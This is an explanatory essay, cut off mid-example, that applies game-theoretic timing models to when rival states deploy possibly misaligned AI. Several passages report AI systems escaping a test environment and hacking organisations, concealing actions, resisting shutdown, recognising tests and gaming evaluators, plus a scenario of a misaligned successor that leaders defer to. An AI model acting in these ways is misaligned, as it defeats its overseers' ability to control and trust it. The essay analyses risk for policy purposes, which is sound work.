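# Whether to deploy advanced AI first or let a rival go first: timing games under alignment risk

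## The decision and the terms needed to analyse it

In a timing game, each player's main choice is when to act. Two rivals developing advanced AI, usually states but sometimes firms, play a timing game whenever each could deploy a powerful system now or later and neither can be certain that the system will do what its developers intend. Deploying early may win a permanent advantage, but a side that waits may leave its rival to take the risk and may learn from what goes wrong.

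In the simplest case, State A has a system it could deploy this month, and State B is about six months behind. A's engineers have tested the system without finding anything alarming, but they cannot rule out that it is misaligned, meaning it will pursue aims they did not intend. If A deploys and the system works, A gets whatever advantage comes from going first. If A deploys and the system fails, A is harmed, B may be too, and B learns something about its own design. If A waits, its engineers get more time, but B may catch up and deploy first, leaving A to observe the result.

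Six months is a realistic figure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, as estimating that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

The first deployer is the side that deploys first, and the second deployer is the side that deploys later or never. Economists call them leader and follower, but these terms don't indicate who has the better technology. The frontrunner, the side with the more capable system, may well hold back, and a side that is behind may deploy first precisely because it is behind. People who write about the race often blur the distinction between building AI first and deploying it first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, warns against letting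 authoritarian states "build AI first". Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a decisive advantage to whoever first achieves artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people on nearly every cognitive task), although the players in Tan's economic model choose when to deploy. Months can pass between building and deploying, and the decision at issue is what a government does in that time.

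It is also unclear who decides. Private companies build the leading American systems, but the government can intervene. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Treating "the United States" as a single player is still a simplification, but such orders make it more reasonable.

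### Developing, using and releasing a system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines deployment as making an AI system available for its intended use. Deployment can be internal, for the developer's own purposes, or external, for customers or the public. Model release means giving other people access to the model, either through an interface that the developer controls or by letting anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Development comes before deployment and release, and includes testing as well as training runs that last weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more.

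These acts carry different risks. A model still in development can do damage if someone steals its weights or if it escapes its test environment. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes such an escape, which came to light a week after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. A misaligned system used internally might write code or help design its successor where few outsiders can see it. Release adds the risk of misuse by strangers, and once the weights can be downloaded, the developer cannot recall them.

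METR, which evaluates AI models, objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that the large laboratories' safety policies centred on tests before public release. It compared these to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger the customer. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back release can itself do harm. If internal use continues, the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else understands widens, and power becomes more concentrated. The paper illustrates this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI system automates a company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, company and government leaders already defer to the successor. A scenario is evidence only that something could happen, but this one shows why it can be a mistake to focus on the date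 of public release.

Anthropic now makes separate timing decisions about training models, launching them, and using them for research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, paused model launches, and adopted a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. A rival that heard only that Anthropic had "paused" would not know which of these activities had stopped.

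Deployment here means putting a system to operational use on a scale that could win an advantage or do serious harm, whether or not the public ever sees it. The definition covers internal use because that is often what wins the prize or causes the harm in a timing game. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes an intelligence feedback loop in which a laboratory with better internal models makes faster progress on the next version. A state could gain that advantage without releasing anything, and its rival might find out months later.

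A state may not be able to withdraw an unsafe system after deploying it. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can do so after one period, which ends the damage. That seems fair for a faulty chatbot but is harder to accept for a very capable misaligned system, which might conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

### Alignment and alignment failure

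Alignment is the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment is the opposite propensity, and it can arise without an obvious blunder. Developers may train a system on a goal that only approximates what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system may also learn the wrong behaviour from training on the right goal. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place.

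An alignment failure occurs when a deployed system pursues aims its developers did not intend and causes serious harm. The term is narrower than misalignment, because it excludes a misaligned system that stays in the laboratory and harms nobody. It also excludes misuse, where the system does what a malicious user wants.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for the worst cases, in which people lose control of a system and cannot easily regain it. The system must be capable of undermining control, have a tendency to do so, and be in an environment where it has the opportunity. A deployer has the most influence over the environment, which includes how critical the systems the AI touches are, what it can access, and what it has permission to do. The same model has far fewer opportunities when it answers customers' questions than when it has access to cloud computing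 on which it could copy itself.

The deployer's choices partly determine the probability of alignment failure. Amodei, disputing the view that the odds are fixed, argues that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. Formal models still often start from a single number. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing between racing and pausing, uses 15% as its estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Such a figure helps show how a decision changes with the risk, but it is not a measurement, and testing will not easily produce one because AI models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

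### A few tools from game theory

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, with gains and losses weighted by their probability. If a deployment has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 500, its expected payoff is 90 − 50 = 40. The number reflects the player's own view. A government that dreads a rival's lead will put a very low value on coming second, and an analyst who thinks the dread is exaggerated still needs that low value to predict what the government will do.

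Suppose now that two states each choose to deploy or to wait. Each gets 6 if both wait, 5 if it deploys alone, 2 if both deploy, and 1 if it waits while the other deploys. A state's *best reply* is the choice that gets it the most, given what the other state does. Here the best reply to waiting is to wait (6 rather than 5), and the best reply to deploying is to deploy (2 rather than 1). A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither state gains by changing only its own choice. This example has one equilibrium in which both states wait and another in which both deploy.

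If the payoff from deploying alone rises from 5 to 7, mutual waiting is no longer an equilibrium. Both states deploy and get 2 each, although each would have got 6 if both had waited. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a similar case, in which a race is the only stable outcome even if both governments accept that it will probably end in ruin. An equilibrium is a prediction about what self-interested players do, and the predicted outcome can be terrible.

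A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses at random with fixed probabilities. With the original numbers, if B waits with probability one half, A's expected payoff is 3.5 whether it waits or deploys. A government presumably wouldn't make this decision at random, but the probabilities can represent its rival's uncertainty about what it will do. *Backward induction* means working out the last move first and reasoning back from it. For example, if B will deploy one month after it sees A succeed, A should value deploying first as a one-month head start, not a permanent one.

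The *discount rate* is the rate at which a payoff's present value falls as the payoff is delayed. At 5% a year, a payoff of 100 a year from now is worth about 95 today. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a rival that has not deployed has a 10% chance of doing so each month, the chance that it still has not deployed after six months is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

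In a close race, waiting reduces the prize's expected value mostly because the rival may deploy first, and only slightly because of discounting. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and disappears as soon as the rival deploys. With the figures just given, a six-month wait cuts its expected value to about 52, while discounting alone would leave about 98. (In continuous time, with a discount rate *r* and a constant hazard rate *h*, a prize *V* that a state plans to take at time *t* is worth *V*e^(−(*r*+*h*)*t*) now, so the two rates add.)

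### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that whoever deploys first gets most of the benefit. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why this might hold for AI firms. Users' prompts and corrections improve a deployed system, which then attracts more users, and customers grow reluctant to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. Tan considers the extreme case, in which the second side gets almost nothing. Each side then has a reason to act earlier than it would without a rival, which economists call preemption.

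The opposite intuition is that going second is better, because the second deployer can see whether the first system works and fix its own design, while the first deployer takes the risk of finding out. Each side would then rather have the other go first, and both may delay in a war of attrition.

Economists have studied both forces in firms' adoption of new technology. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys models in which the hope of a lead over competitors speeds up the first adoption, and others in which the chance to watch a competitor's results delays it. Choi and colleagues find both effects in a single model of AI deployment. Firms in that model sometimes rush out systems they would have held back if they had decided together, and sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experiment.

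### The questions to answer, in order

1. What does each side get from going first, and what from going second? This takes at least four estimates, two for each side, and they need not match. They also change over time, so the comparison has to be between going first and going second at a given date.

2. Who bears the harm if the first deployment fails? Private harm falls on the first deployer alone and gives the other side a reason to let it go ahead. Shared harm falls on both sides alike. Tan argues that in this case waiting offers no protection, and that the size of the catastrophe drops out of the choice between deploying and waiting.

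3. What do testing and observation reveal? A side can test its own system, and it can watch its rival's. What the second deployer learns about its own system from the first deployment is the information spillover. It depends on the correlation of designs, which is how far the safety of one side's system predicts the safety of the other's, and on whether anyone outside can see the failure at all.

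4. Would waiting hold? Waiting is stable if neither side gains by deploying or racing ahead while the other holds back. Much depends on the detection lag, the time between one side's stopping or starting and the other side's finding out, and internal deployment can make that lag long. The models disagree here. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* a high enough risk of catastrophe makes a pause the rational reply, whereas Tan, who takes the rival's acceleration as given, finds that a larger shared catastrophe does not restrain a race already under way.

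5. What could change the answer? A better safety test, a way to verify that the other side has stopped, a stolen set of weights or a shorter lead might each turn a wait into a rush, or a rush into a wait. If a modest error in one estimate would reverse the conclusion, that estimate is the one to check first.

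## Drawing the payoff curves and testing for a race to be first

Economists compare going first with going second at every date by drawing two curves. The horizontal axis shows the date *t* of the first deployment by either side. The leader's curve, L(*t*), shows the expected payoff of the side that deploys at *t*. The follower's curve, F(*t*), shows the expected payoff of its rival, which sees the deployment and then makes its best response, which may be to deploy at once, years later or never. Both payoffs are discounted to today.

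F(3) is what a side gets if its rival deploys first in year three, not what it gets by deploying second in that year.

*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) plots the curves for the best-known model of technology adoption, which have a typical shape. Early on, F lies above L and it is best to wait. Later, L lies above F and each firm would rather be first. Much later, the curves merge because the technology has become so attractive that the second firm follows the first immediately.

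### The example in numbers

Two equal rivals, A and B, are developing systems that become safer as their engineers work on them. A system deployed after *t* years has an alignment failure risk of *x* = e^(−0.5*t*). The first deployer gets 100 if its system is safe and −100 if it fails. The second deployer gets 30 if the first succeeds, since some of the benefit is left over, and 60 if the first fails, since its rival is weakened and it has learned from the failure. A failure directly harms only the side that deployed, whereas in Tan's model it harms both. The discount rate is 10% a year.

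The first deployer's expected payoff before discounting is 100(1 − *x*) − 100*x*, or 100 − 200*x*. The second deployer's is 30(1 − *x*) + 60*x*, or 30 + 30*x*. With discounting,

L(*t*) = e^(−0.1*t*) × (100 − 200*x*)

F(*t*) = e^(−0.1*t*) × (30 + 30*x*)

| First deployment (years from now) | Risk of failure | L, going first | F, going second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −100.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 61% | −19.3 | 43.6 |
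| 2 | 37% | 21.6 | 33.6 |
| 2.38 | 30% | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| 3 | 22% | 41.0 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 14% | 48.9 | 22.8 |
| 4.97 | 8% | 50.7 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 5% | 49.4 | 17.3 |

A developer with no rival would deploy at the peak of L. Waiting reduces the expected loss from failure by 100*x* a year, but it also delays a payoff of 100 − 200*x*, and discounting at 10% reduces the value of that payoff by 10 − 20*x* a year. The two rates are equal after 4.97 years, when the failure risk *x* is 1/12, or about 8%. Deploying then gives an expected payoff of about 51 after discounting.

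To test for a race, compare the two curves at that date. Here L is 50.7 and F is 19.8, so each side wants to be the one that deploys. (If F were the higher of the two, each side would want the other to go first, which is a different game.)

### Dates fixed in advance

Wanting to be first does not by itself produce a rush. Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) analyses two firms deciding when to adopt a cost-cutting technology. Adopting first lets a firm profit at its rival's expense, but a firm that waits may pay less for the technology. In Hoppe's account of the model, both firms choose their dates at the start and can't change them, which is equivalent to assuming that neither ever learns of the other's move. Although the firms are identical, in equilibrium they adopt at different dates, and the earlier one earns more.

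Some figures that Steg gives for a model of this type help explain why the second firm accepts this. Adopting costs 1 today, and the cost falls by about 8% a year. The discount rate is 2%. A sole adopter earns 0.03 a year, two adopters earn 0.012 each, and a firm without the technology earns nothing. Solving the model with these figures shows that one firm adopts after 15.1 years and the other after 26.5, with payoffs of 0.36 and 0.28 respectively.

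Suppose the second firm switched to a date just before 15.1 years. Its rival, bound by its own plan, would still adopt moments later, and the two would share the market from then on. The second firm would get 0.22, less than the 0.28 it gets by staying second. The first adopter's commitment to its date therefore protects it from being preempted.

### Why neither side can wait for its preferred date

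Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, removed the commitment. Their firms see each other adopt and can respond immediately. The equilibrium must also be *subgame perfect*, which rules out empty threats by requiring that each firm's plan still be in its interest whenever the time comes to carry it out.

In the example with Steg's figures, a firm whose rival beats it to the 15.1-year date now waits until 26.5 years instead of adopting moments later. Adopting right away would still be profitable, but each year of delay up to 26.5 years saves more on the cost of adoption than the 0.012 of income it gives up. The firm that jumped ahead therefore has the market to itself for more than eleven years and gets 0.36 instead of 0.22. Jumping ahead is now better than staying second, so Reinganum's outcome no longer holds.

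The same thing happens in the deployment example:

1. Suppose A plans to deploy after 4.97 years. If B lets it, B gets 19.8.
2. If B deploys a month earlier instead, it gets almost 50.7. L is nearly flat around its peak, so the extra risk costs B only about 0.01.
3. A can foresee this, and would do better to deploy a little before B. B can foresee that too.
4. The gain from going slightly earlier shrinks but doesn't disappear. At three years, going first is worth 41.0 and going second 27.2. At two and a half years, the figures are 33.3 and 30.1.
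5. At 2.38 years both roles are worth 30.8, and the undercutting stops. At 2.3 years a side would get 29.1 by deploying, but 31.4 if its rival did.

Each side can work out these moves in advance, so one of them deploys after about 2.4 years, with a 30% risk of failure. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side is equally likely to be the one that deploys. Before that date, neither side wants to go first, because L is below F and still rising.

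Economists call this result *rent equalization*. The rent is the extra payoff from being first, and competition for it makes the first deployment earlier until the rent is gone. The first deployer expects about 31 instead of 51. The second deployer's payoff rises from 19.8 to 30.8, but the two payoffs together fall from 70.5 to 61.7. If A and B could toss a coin for the right to deploy at 4.97 years and be sure that the loser would hold back, each would expect 35.2 before the toss, and both would prefer that to the race. But they would need some way to bind the loser, who would otherwise gain by deploying before the winner.

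Fudenberg and Tirole prove rent equalization only for two firms, and show that it need not hold with more than two. An analyst who adds a third serious contender therefore can't assume that the payoffs will still be equal.

### What determines the risk at deployment

The curves cross where 100 − 200*x* = 30 + 30*x*, so *x* = 70/230, or 30%. Neither the discount rate nor the speed of learning appears in that equation. If both sides' engineers made progress twice as fast, a lone developer would deploy at a failure risk of about 5% instead of 8%. Two racing sides would still deploy at 30%, after 1.2 years. In this example, faster safety research that benefits both sides equally makes racing sides deploy sooner without reducing the risk they accept.

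The crossing point also depends on what the second deployer gets if the first deployment succeeds. If that payoff were 0 instead of 30, the curves would cross at 1.9 years with a 38% risk. If it were 60, they would cross at 3.2 years with a 20% risk. Governments accept bad odds because they fear being left with nothing, so this payoff deserves as much attention as the size of the prize, which is the usual subject of public argument about the race.

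### When a late joint adoption survives

Fudenberg and Tirole's model also allows outcomes other than preemption. If the gain from jumping ahead is small enough, the firms can also settle on adopting together at a late date, and neither will want to adopt sooner.

In Steg's figures for this case, each firm now earns 0.006 a year as long as neither has adopted, and a sole adopter earns 0.022 instead of 0.03. The best date to adopt first is 22.9 years, with a payoff of 0.41. But the rival would follow at 26.5 years, so the first adopter would have the market to itself for less than four years, and it would give up the old income early. If both firms wait and adopt together after 35.2 years, each gets 0.42. Any agreed joint date between about 28 and 35 years is an equilibrium, because neither firm would gain more by adopting alone earlier. A race at 13.1 years, with a payoff of 0.35, also remains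 an equilibrium. Which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

A joint date works only if the second firm would follow quickly and the firms do reasonably well in the meantime. The deployment example does not meet these conditions. If A and B agreed to deploy on the same day, and chance decided which counted as first, the best date would be at 4.1 years and each would expect a payoff of 35.9, but either could get about 49 by deploying a day early.

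Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, considers a technology that may fail and whose true cost becomes public once someone adopts it. Joint late adoption then breaks down because, depending on the payoffs, a firm wants either to adopt an instant before its rival or to wait an instant and see whether the technology was worth having. Two states that agreed to deploy a possibly misaligned system at the same moment would face the same temptations.

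### What happens at the crossing point

The argument that deployment moves back to the crossing point is simple, but it is hard to specify what the players do there. L is still rising at that point, so a side will deploy only if it expects its rival to deploy immediately if it waits. Yet both must avoid deploying at exactly the same time, which is the worst outcome in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, and continuous time has no "next moment" in which the rival could act. Fudenberg and Tirole dealt with this by treating time as an infinitely fine series of steps, with each firm adopting at each step with some probability.

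Tsay (2012), in *Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology*, showed that Fudenberg and Tirole's assumptions don't guarantee that the preemption equilibrium exists. The economic argument may still be right, but anyone using it should check that the equilibrium exists for their own payoff curves. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, proved a general existence result for preemption games, including games with random payoffs. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, returned to the original model but let the firms act only on separate dates, such as the first of each month. Exactly one symmetric equilibrium exists for any such calendar, and as the gaps between dates shrink, its outcome approaches the one Fudenberg and Tirole described.

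Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, show that if F starts at or above L and never rises, the first move comes when the lower of the two curves peaks. They assume that if both sides try to move at once, a coin toss picks one and the other can reconsider. In the deployment example, the first move comes at 2.38 years.

Without such a tiebreak, a race that starts late can end with both sides deploying at once. Suppose A and B realise only after three years that they are rivals, when L is 41.0 and F is 27.2, and suppose M, the payoff to each from deploying simultaneously, is 0. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) describes an equilibrium in which each side tries to deploy with probability (L − F)/(L − M) in each of a rapid series of rounds. That probability is 34% here, and the overall chance that both deploy at once is 20%.

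### The assumptions that do the work

*Each side can see the other's move.* The second deployer's payoff assumes that it notices the first deployment and adjusts to it. If deployments are hidden, as internal ones may be, the situation is closer to Reinganum's model, where a rival sticks to its plan and there is less to gain from deploying first. But secrecy removes the incentive to rush only if the prize depends on how the rival reacts. A state that gains a lasting lead from using its system in secret still wants to deploy early.

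*Deployment is irreversible.* If the first deployer could easily withdraw, deploying would not settle who is first. Being able to withdraw also reduces the first deployer's loss from failure, which can make the race worse. If shutting down a failing system limited that loss to 50, the curves would cross at 1.9 years, and one side would deploy with a 39% risk of failure. This is a reason to be cautious about off switches that governments trust too much.

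The model assumes that both sides know how fast safety improves, but real engineers do not have a formula for *x*. Steg and Thijssen study firms whose future profits move at random, so nobody can tell in advance whether going first or second will be better. A firm may then move before its ideal date because it fears that a race could break out while it waits. Secrecy has the opposite effect. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that firms wait longer on average when each keeps its progress to itself than when progress is public. Openness about capabilities can therefore speed up a race, even if it is useful for other reasons.

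When one side is stronger, the weaker side's curves set the date, because the stronger side only has to move before its rival would want to. Suppose A is six months ahead of B in safety work and the payoffs are unchanged. B would start to prefer going first at 2.82 years, so A deploys just before then, with a 24% risk of failure. The expected payoffs are no longer equal, at 38.6 for A and 28.1 for B. A uses most of its six-month lead for about five extra months of safety work. The resulting risk is a real improvement on the 30% with equal rivals, but it is still far above the 8% that A would accept if B didn't exist.

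### Doubts about whether the rival can move first

Hendricks relaxes a different assumption, that each side knows its rival is able to go first. Some firms in the model are innovators, which can adopt whenever they like. Others are imitators, which lack the skills or equipment to go first but can copy a rival once it has adopted. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's. A state that could not build the first advanced system, but could reproduce one after seeing it, would be an imitator.

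Even a small doubt about whether the rival can go first undoes the simple preemption result. If innovators were certain to move at the crossing point and that date passed without a move, each side would conclude that the other was an imitator and wait until the top of L. An innovator could exploit this by waiting past the crossing point to pass for an imitator, so innovators can't be certain to move there in equilibrium. Instead, they wait until some later date and then move at random, and they are sure to have moved by the top of L if nobody else has. The longer nothing happens, the more each side believes that the other can't go first.

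Some of the rent then remains, however small the doubt, and Hendricks notes that the delay can be long even when the doubt is slight. In the deployment example, the delay is short. If each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other cannot go first, neither deploys before 2.42 years, about two weeks past the crossing point, and an innovator's expected payoff rises only from 30.8 to 31.7. With a 50% chance, neither deploys before 2.81 years, when the risk is 25%, and the expected payoff is 38.4.

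The delay is short because F falls while L rises, so the penalty for being beaten grows quickly with each month of waiting. If F rose too, doubt would delay the sides much longer. Hendricks works out a simple case where both curves rise in straight lines. If F is nine-tenths as steep as L, even a 1% doubt makes the sides wait for 63% of the time between the crossing point and the top of L.

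## Testing for a contest to go second

The comparison at the peak of L can also favour the second deployer. Suppose that in the running example the second deployer gets 90 instead of 30 if the first deployment succeeds, perhaps because it can copy most of what worked. It still gets 60 if the first deployment fails, and the first deployer's payoffs don't change. L therefore still peaks after 4.97 years, but the follower's curve is now

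F(*t*) = e^(−0.1*t*) × (90 − 30*x*)

At 4.97 years, going first is worth 50.7 and going second 53.2. Each side wants someone to deploy, but would rather the rival did it. Going second stays more valuable until 5.67 years, when the failure risk is 1/17, or about 6%. For the eight months in between, the two sides are in a war of attrition.

### How long each side holds out

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. The University of Maryland's *War of attrition* lists the assumptions of the biological version. Two animals compete for something they cannot share by displaying at each other, and the burden of displaying grows the longer it lasts. The animal willing to bear the greater burden wins, and both bear only as much as the loser was willing to. Neither animal learns anything during the contest, whereas AI developers keep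 testing and improving their systems while they wait.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, give a general analysis for two players who each choose when to concede, which here means deploying first. In their definition of a war of attrition, going second must give a higher payoff than either going first or moving at the same moment as the rival, and the payoff from going first must fall over time.

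The last condition separates a war of attrition from ordinary patience. In the changed example, F is also above L in year two, but L is still rising then, so a side gives nothing up by waiting. After 4.97 years, waiting lowers a side's payoff from going first, so it will wait only if its rival might go first in the meantime.

That gives a formula for how likely the rival must be to move. Suppose nobody has deployed by time *t*, and A is deciding whether to deploy now or wait a very short time d*t*. Let *h* be B's hazard rate, so B deploys during that time with probability *h* d*t*. If B does, A gains F − L. If B doesn't, A can still deploy, but L has fallen by −L′ d*t*, where L′ is the slope of L. The expected gain and the loss are equal when

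*h* = −L′ / (F − L)

A would wait if B were more likely to move than this, and would deploy at once if B were less likely to. A is willing to randomize only when *h* equals this value, and the same is true of B. So in the symmetric equilibrium, both sides deploy at random at this rate.

Suppose that going second is always worth 20 more than going first, and that each side loses 5 for each year it waits. Then *h* is 5/20, or 25% a year. Either side would wait four years on average if the other never deployed, but the contest ends when one of them deploys, so it lasts two years on average. Each side therefore loses an average of 10 by waiting, and their combined loss of 20 equals the advantage of going second. Neither expects to do better than if it had deployed on the first day. Doubling the advantage of going second would double the expected delay and leave both sides no better off.

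The numbers in the deployment example change over time. At 5.2 years, L is falling by 0.65 a year and F exceeds L by 1.56, so *h* is about 0.41 a year, or roughly 3.4% a month for each side.

| First deployment (years from now) | L, going first | F, going second | *h* for each side, per year | Chance that neither has deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.97 | 50.7 | 53.2 | 0 | 100% |
| 5.2 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 0.41 | 92% |
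| 5.4 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 1.4 | 67% |
| 5.5 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 2.7 | 46% |
| 5.6 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 8.0 | 18% |
| 5.67 | 50.1 | 50.1 | no limit | 0% |

The hazard rate *h* climbs because the loss from waiting grows while the gain from going second shrinks. From 5.67 years on, L is above F, so any side that had not deployed would race to do so. Because *h* grows without limit as that date approaches, one side is certain to have deployed before it. The average delay beyond 4.97 years is about six months.

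Each side's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 50.7, compared with 30.8 in the race. The first deployer gains about 20, even though its own payoffs from success and failure are unchanged, because its rival no longer has a reason to rush. The game changes from a race to a contest to go second when the second deployer's payoff after a success passes about 85. Just below that figure, the race is mild. At 80, the first side deploys after 4.4 years with an 11% risk of failure.

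### When one side always yields

Random waiting is only one possible outcome. If A is convinced that B will never go first, A's best reply is to deploy at 4.97 years, and B's best reply to that is to wait. A gets 50.7 and B gets 53.2, with no delay. The same equilibrium exists with the roles reversed. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson show that there is also a continuum of equilibria in between, in which one side deploys at the outset with some probability and, if it doesn't, both hold out at the rates given by the formula. Even an analyst who knows both curves exactly can't tell from them alone whether the delay will be zero or several months.

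This ambiguity generally remains when the players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) find that a war of attrition in which each side has private information also generally has a continuum of equilibria. The probabilities of the different player types determine whether the equilibria differ in how aggressive one side is relative to the other or in how many types give in immediately.

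Differences between the sides narrow the possibilities further. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson point out that in most economic applications with a fixed end date, both sides can wait a random length of time only if the payoff from going first falls to the payoff from holding out to the end at exactly the same moment for each player. They expect this only when the players are symmetric. In *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) reach a similar conclusion for contests in which payoffs fluctuate randomly while the players wait. The equilibria with random waiting disappear if the players also get different payoffs from conceding.

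In the deployment example, a lead of six months in safety work is enough to settle who goes first. Suppose A's system becomes safer on the same schedule as before, and B's is six months behind:

1. From 5.56 years on, A would rather go first than second. B would still rather go second until 6.24 years.
2. B therefore knows that A will deploy by 5.56 years at the latest. Waiting for that is worth at least 50.5 to B, while going first is never worth more than 48.2.
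3. A can foresee that B will wait, so A gains nothing by holding out. It deploys at its own best date, 4.97 years, with an 8% risk of failure.

A expects a payoff of 50.7 and B expects 53.2. With the original payoffs and the same six-month gap, A had to deploy after about 2.8 years, with a 24% risk, to stay ahead of B. In this version A still goes first, but at the date it would have chosen if B didn't exist.

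The random equilibrium is also hard to believe for unequal sides because each side's rate of yielding depends on the other side's costs and gains. If waiting costs A 5 a year and B 10, and going second is worth 20 more to each, B yields at a rate of 25% a year and A at 50%, even though waiting hurts A less. Most of the literature concentrates on random waiting, but Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson cite Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson as arguing for the equilibria in which one side yields immediately.

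Two states are never exactly alike, so predicting that each will wait years for the other to deploy first requires a further reason. The most plausible one is that they disagree about their positions. The argument for A's early deployment assumes that both sides know who is ahead and by how much. If each thought the other was about to deploy, both could wait well past the dates that would be best for them.

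### Where the advantage of going second comes from

*Watching the rival.* The first deployment may reveal whether the technology works. In a model that Hoppe published in 2000 and describes in the survey, a new technology is good with a known probability and otherwise worthless, and everyone learns which as soon as one firm adopts it. If success is likely enough, the firms race as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Below a critical probability, each firm would rather go second, and the first to adopt does so at the date that is best for it.

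Hoppe concludes from this that a slightly lower chance of success can make both firms better off, because it turns a wasteful race into a waiting game. The same could happen with deployment if bad news about safety made each side more interested in the other's results. But the benefit comes from the change in behaviour, so there is none if both sides ignore the news.

With more than two players, the delay can be longer or permanent. In a 1992 model by Mariotti that Hoppe discusses, firms wait for others to reveal a technology's quality, and there is some chance that nobody ever adopts it. Kapur (1995) assumes that each adoption only partly reveals the quality, so the remaining firms go through a series of waiting contests.

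Chamley and Gale (1994) study investors who each hold a little evidence about the state of the economy and can infer what others know only from whether those others invest. If many invest early, the rest follow, but if few do, investment can stop altogether, even when the investors' combined evidence would have justified it. A lack of deployment is then weak evidence about whether deployment would have been a mistake.

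These models generally treat the first adoption as a clear signal about what the others should do. If the second deployer learned less than that from a real AI failure, going second would be less valuable.

A second deployer may also save money by copying. In *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022) model two firms entering a market in which the pioneer's efforts help its follower. Both firms wait, hoping to follow, and the first entry comes too late. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* changes a standard model of competing investors only by lowering the second firm's entry cost. That change alone makes firms prefer going second even when demand is high, when they would otherwise compete to go first.

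How hard it is to imitate an AI system depends partly on security. If B can steal the weights of a system that A has shown to work, B may get most of the benefit without years of development. That would raise B's payoff from going second, and A would have less reason to fear that B will go first. It would also lower A's payoff from succeeding, which is fixed at 100 in the running example, so an analyst considering theft has to change both payoffs.

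The second side can also use the extra time to improve its system, whether or not it learns anything from the first. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) assume in *Better Late than Early* that a product's quality rises steadily until a firm puts it on the market, and that each firm can do this only once. The first firm has the market to itself for a while, and then the second enters with a better product.

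The test used here comes from Dutta and colleagues. If the curves cross before L peaks, the firms race. If they cross later, or not at all, one firm enters at the peak of L while the other keeps developing and earns more, which they call a maturation equilibrium. In their worked example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they value quality, because the two products then compete less directly on price.

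Later work casts doubt on how often this happens. Hoppe reports that she and Lehmann-Grube re-examined a version of the model with such customers and found that it always produces a race if quality improves at no cost. The second firm has an advantage only when development is expensive enough. So anyone who argues that a state will hold back because its system keeps getting better also has to show that the improvement is worth more than the time the rival spends as the only deployer.

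Dutta and colleagues also consider how a firm can ensure that it goes second. If a new product would reduce an established firm's existing sales, that firm's best date for going first is later than a newcomer's. The newcomer can let its own best date pass without acting, which convinces the established firm that the newcomer intends to follow, so the established firm goes first. A state could send a similar signal by visibly declining to deploy a system that was ready, provided the rival could tell it was ready.

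### How new information turns waiting into a race

In the running example, the game changes type on a date that both sides can calculate in advance. In *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003) make the change depend on news instead. Two identical firms can invest in a project that is either good or bad. From time to time, both see the same favourable or unfavourable signal, which is correct with a known probability, and use it to update their shared belief *p* that the project is good.

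The first firm to invest pays the cost without knowing whether the project is good. If it is, that firm gets a larger share of the market than the second. But its investment immediately reveals the project's quality to its rival, which then invests only if the project is good and so never loses money. Whether the larger market share is worth more than this information depends on how likely the firms think the project is to be good.

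In the paper's worked example, investing costs 2. If the project is good, the first investor earns 13.3 and the second 13, and if both invest simultaneously they earn 13.2 each. A bad project earns nothing. The expected payoffs are

first: 13.3*p* − 2

second: (13 − 2)*p* = 11*p*

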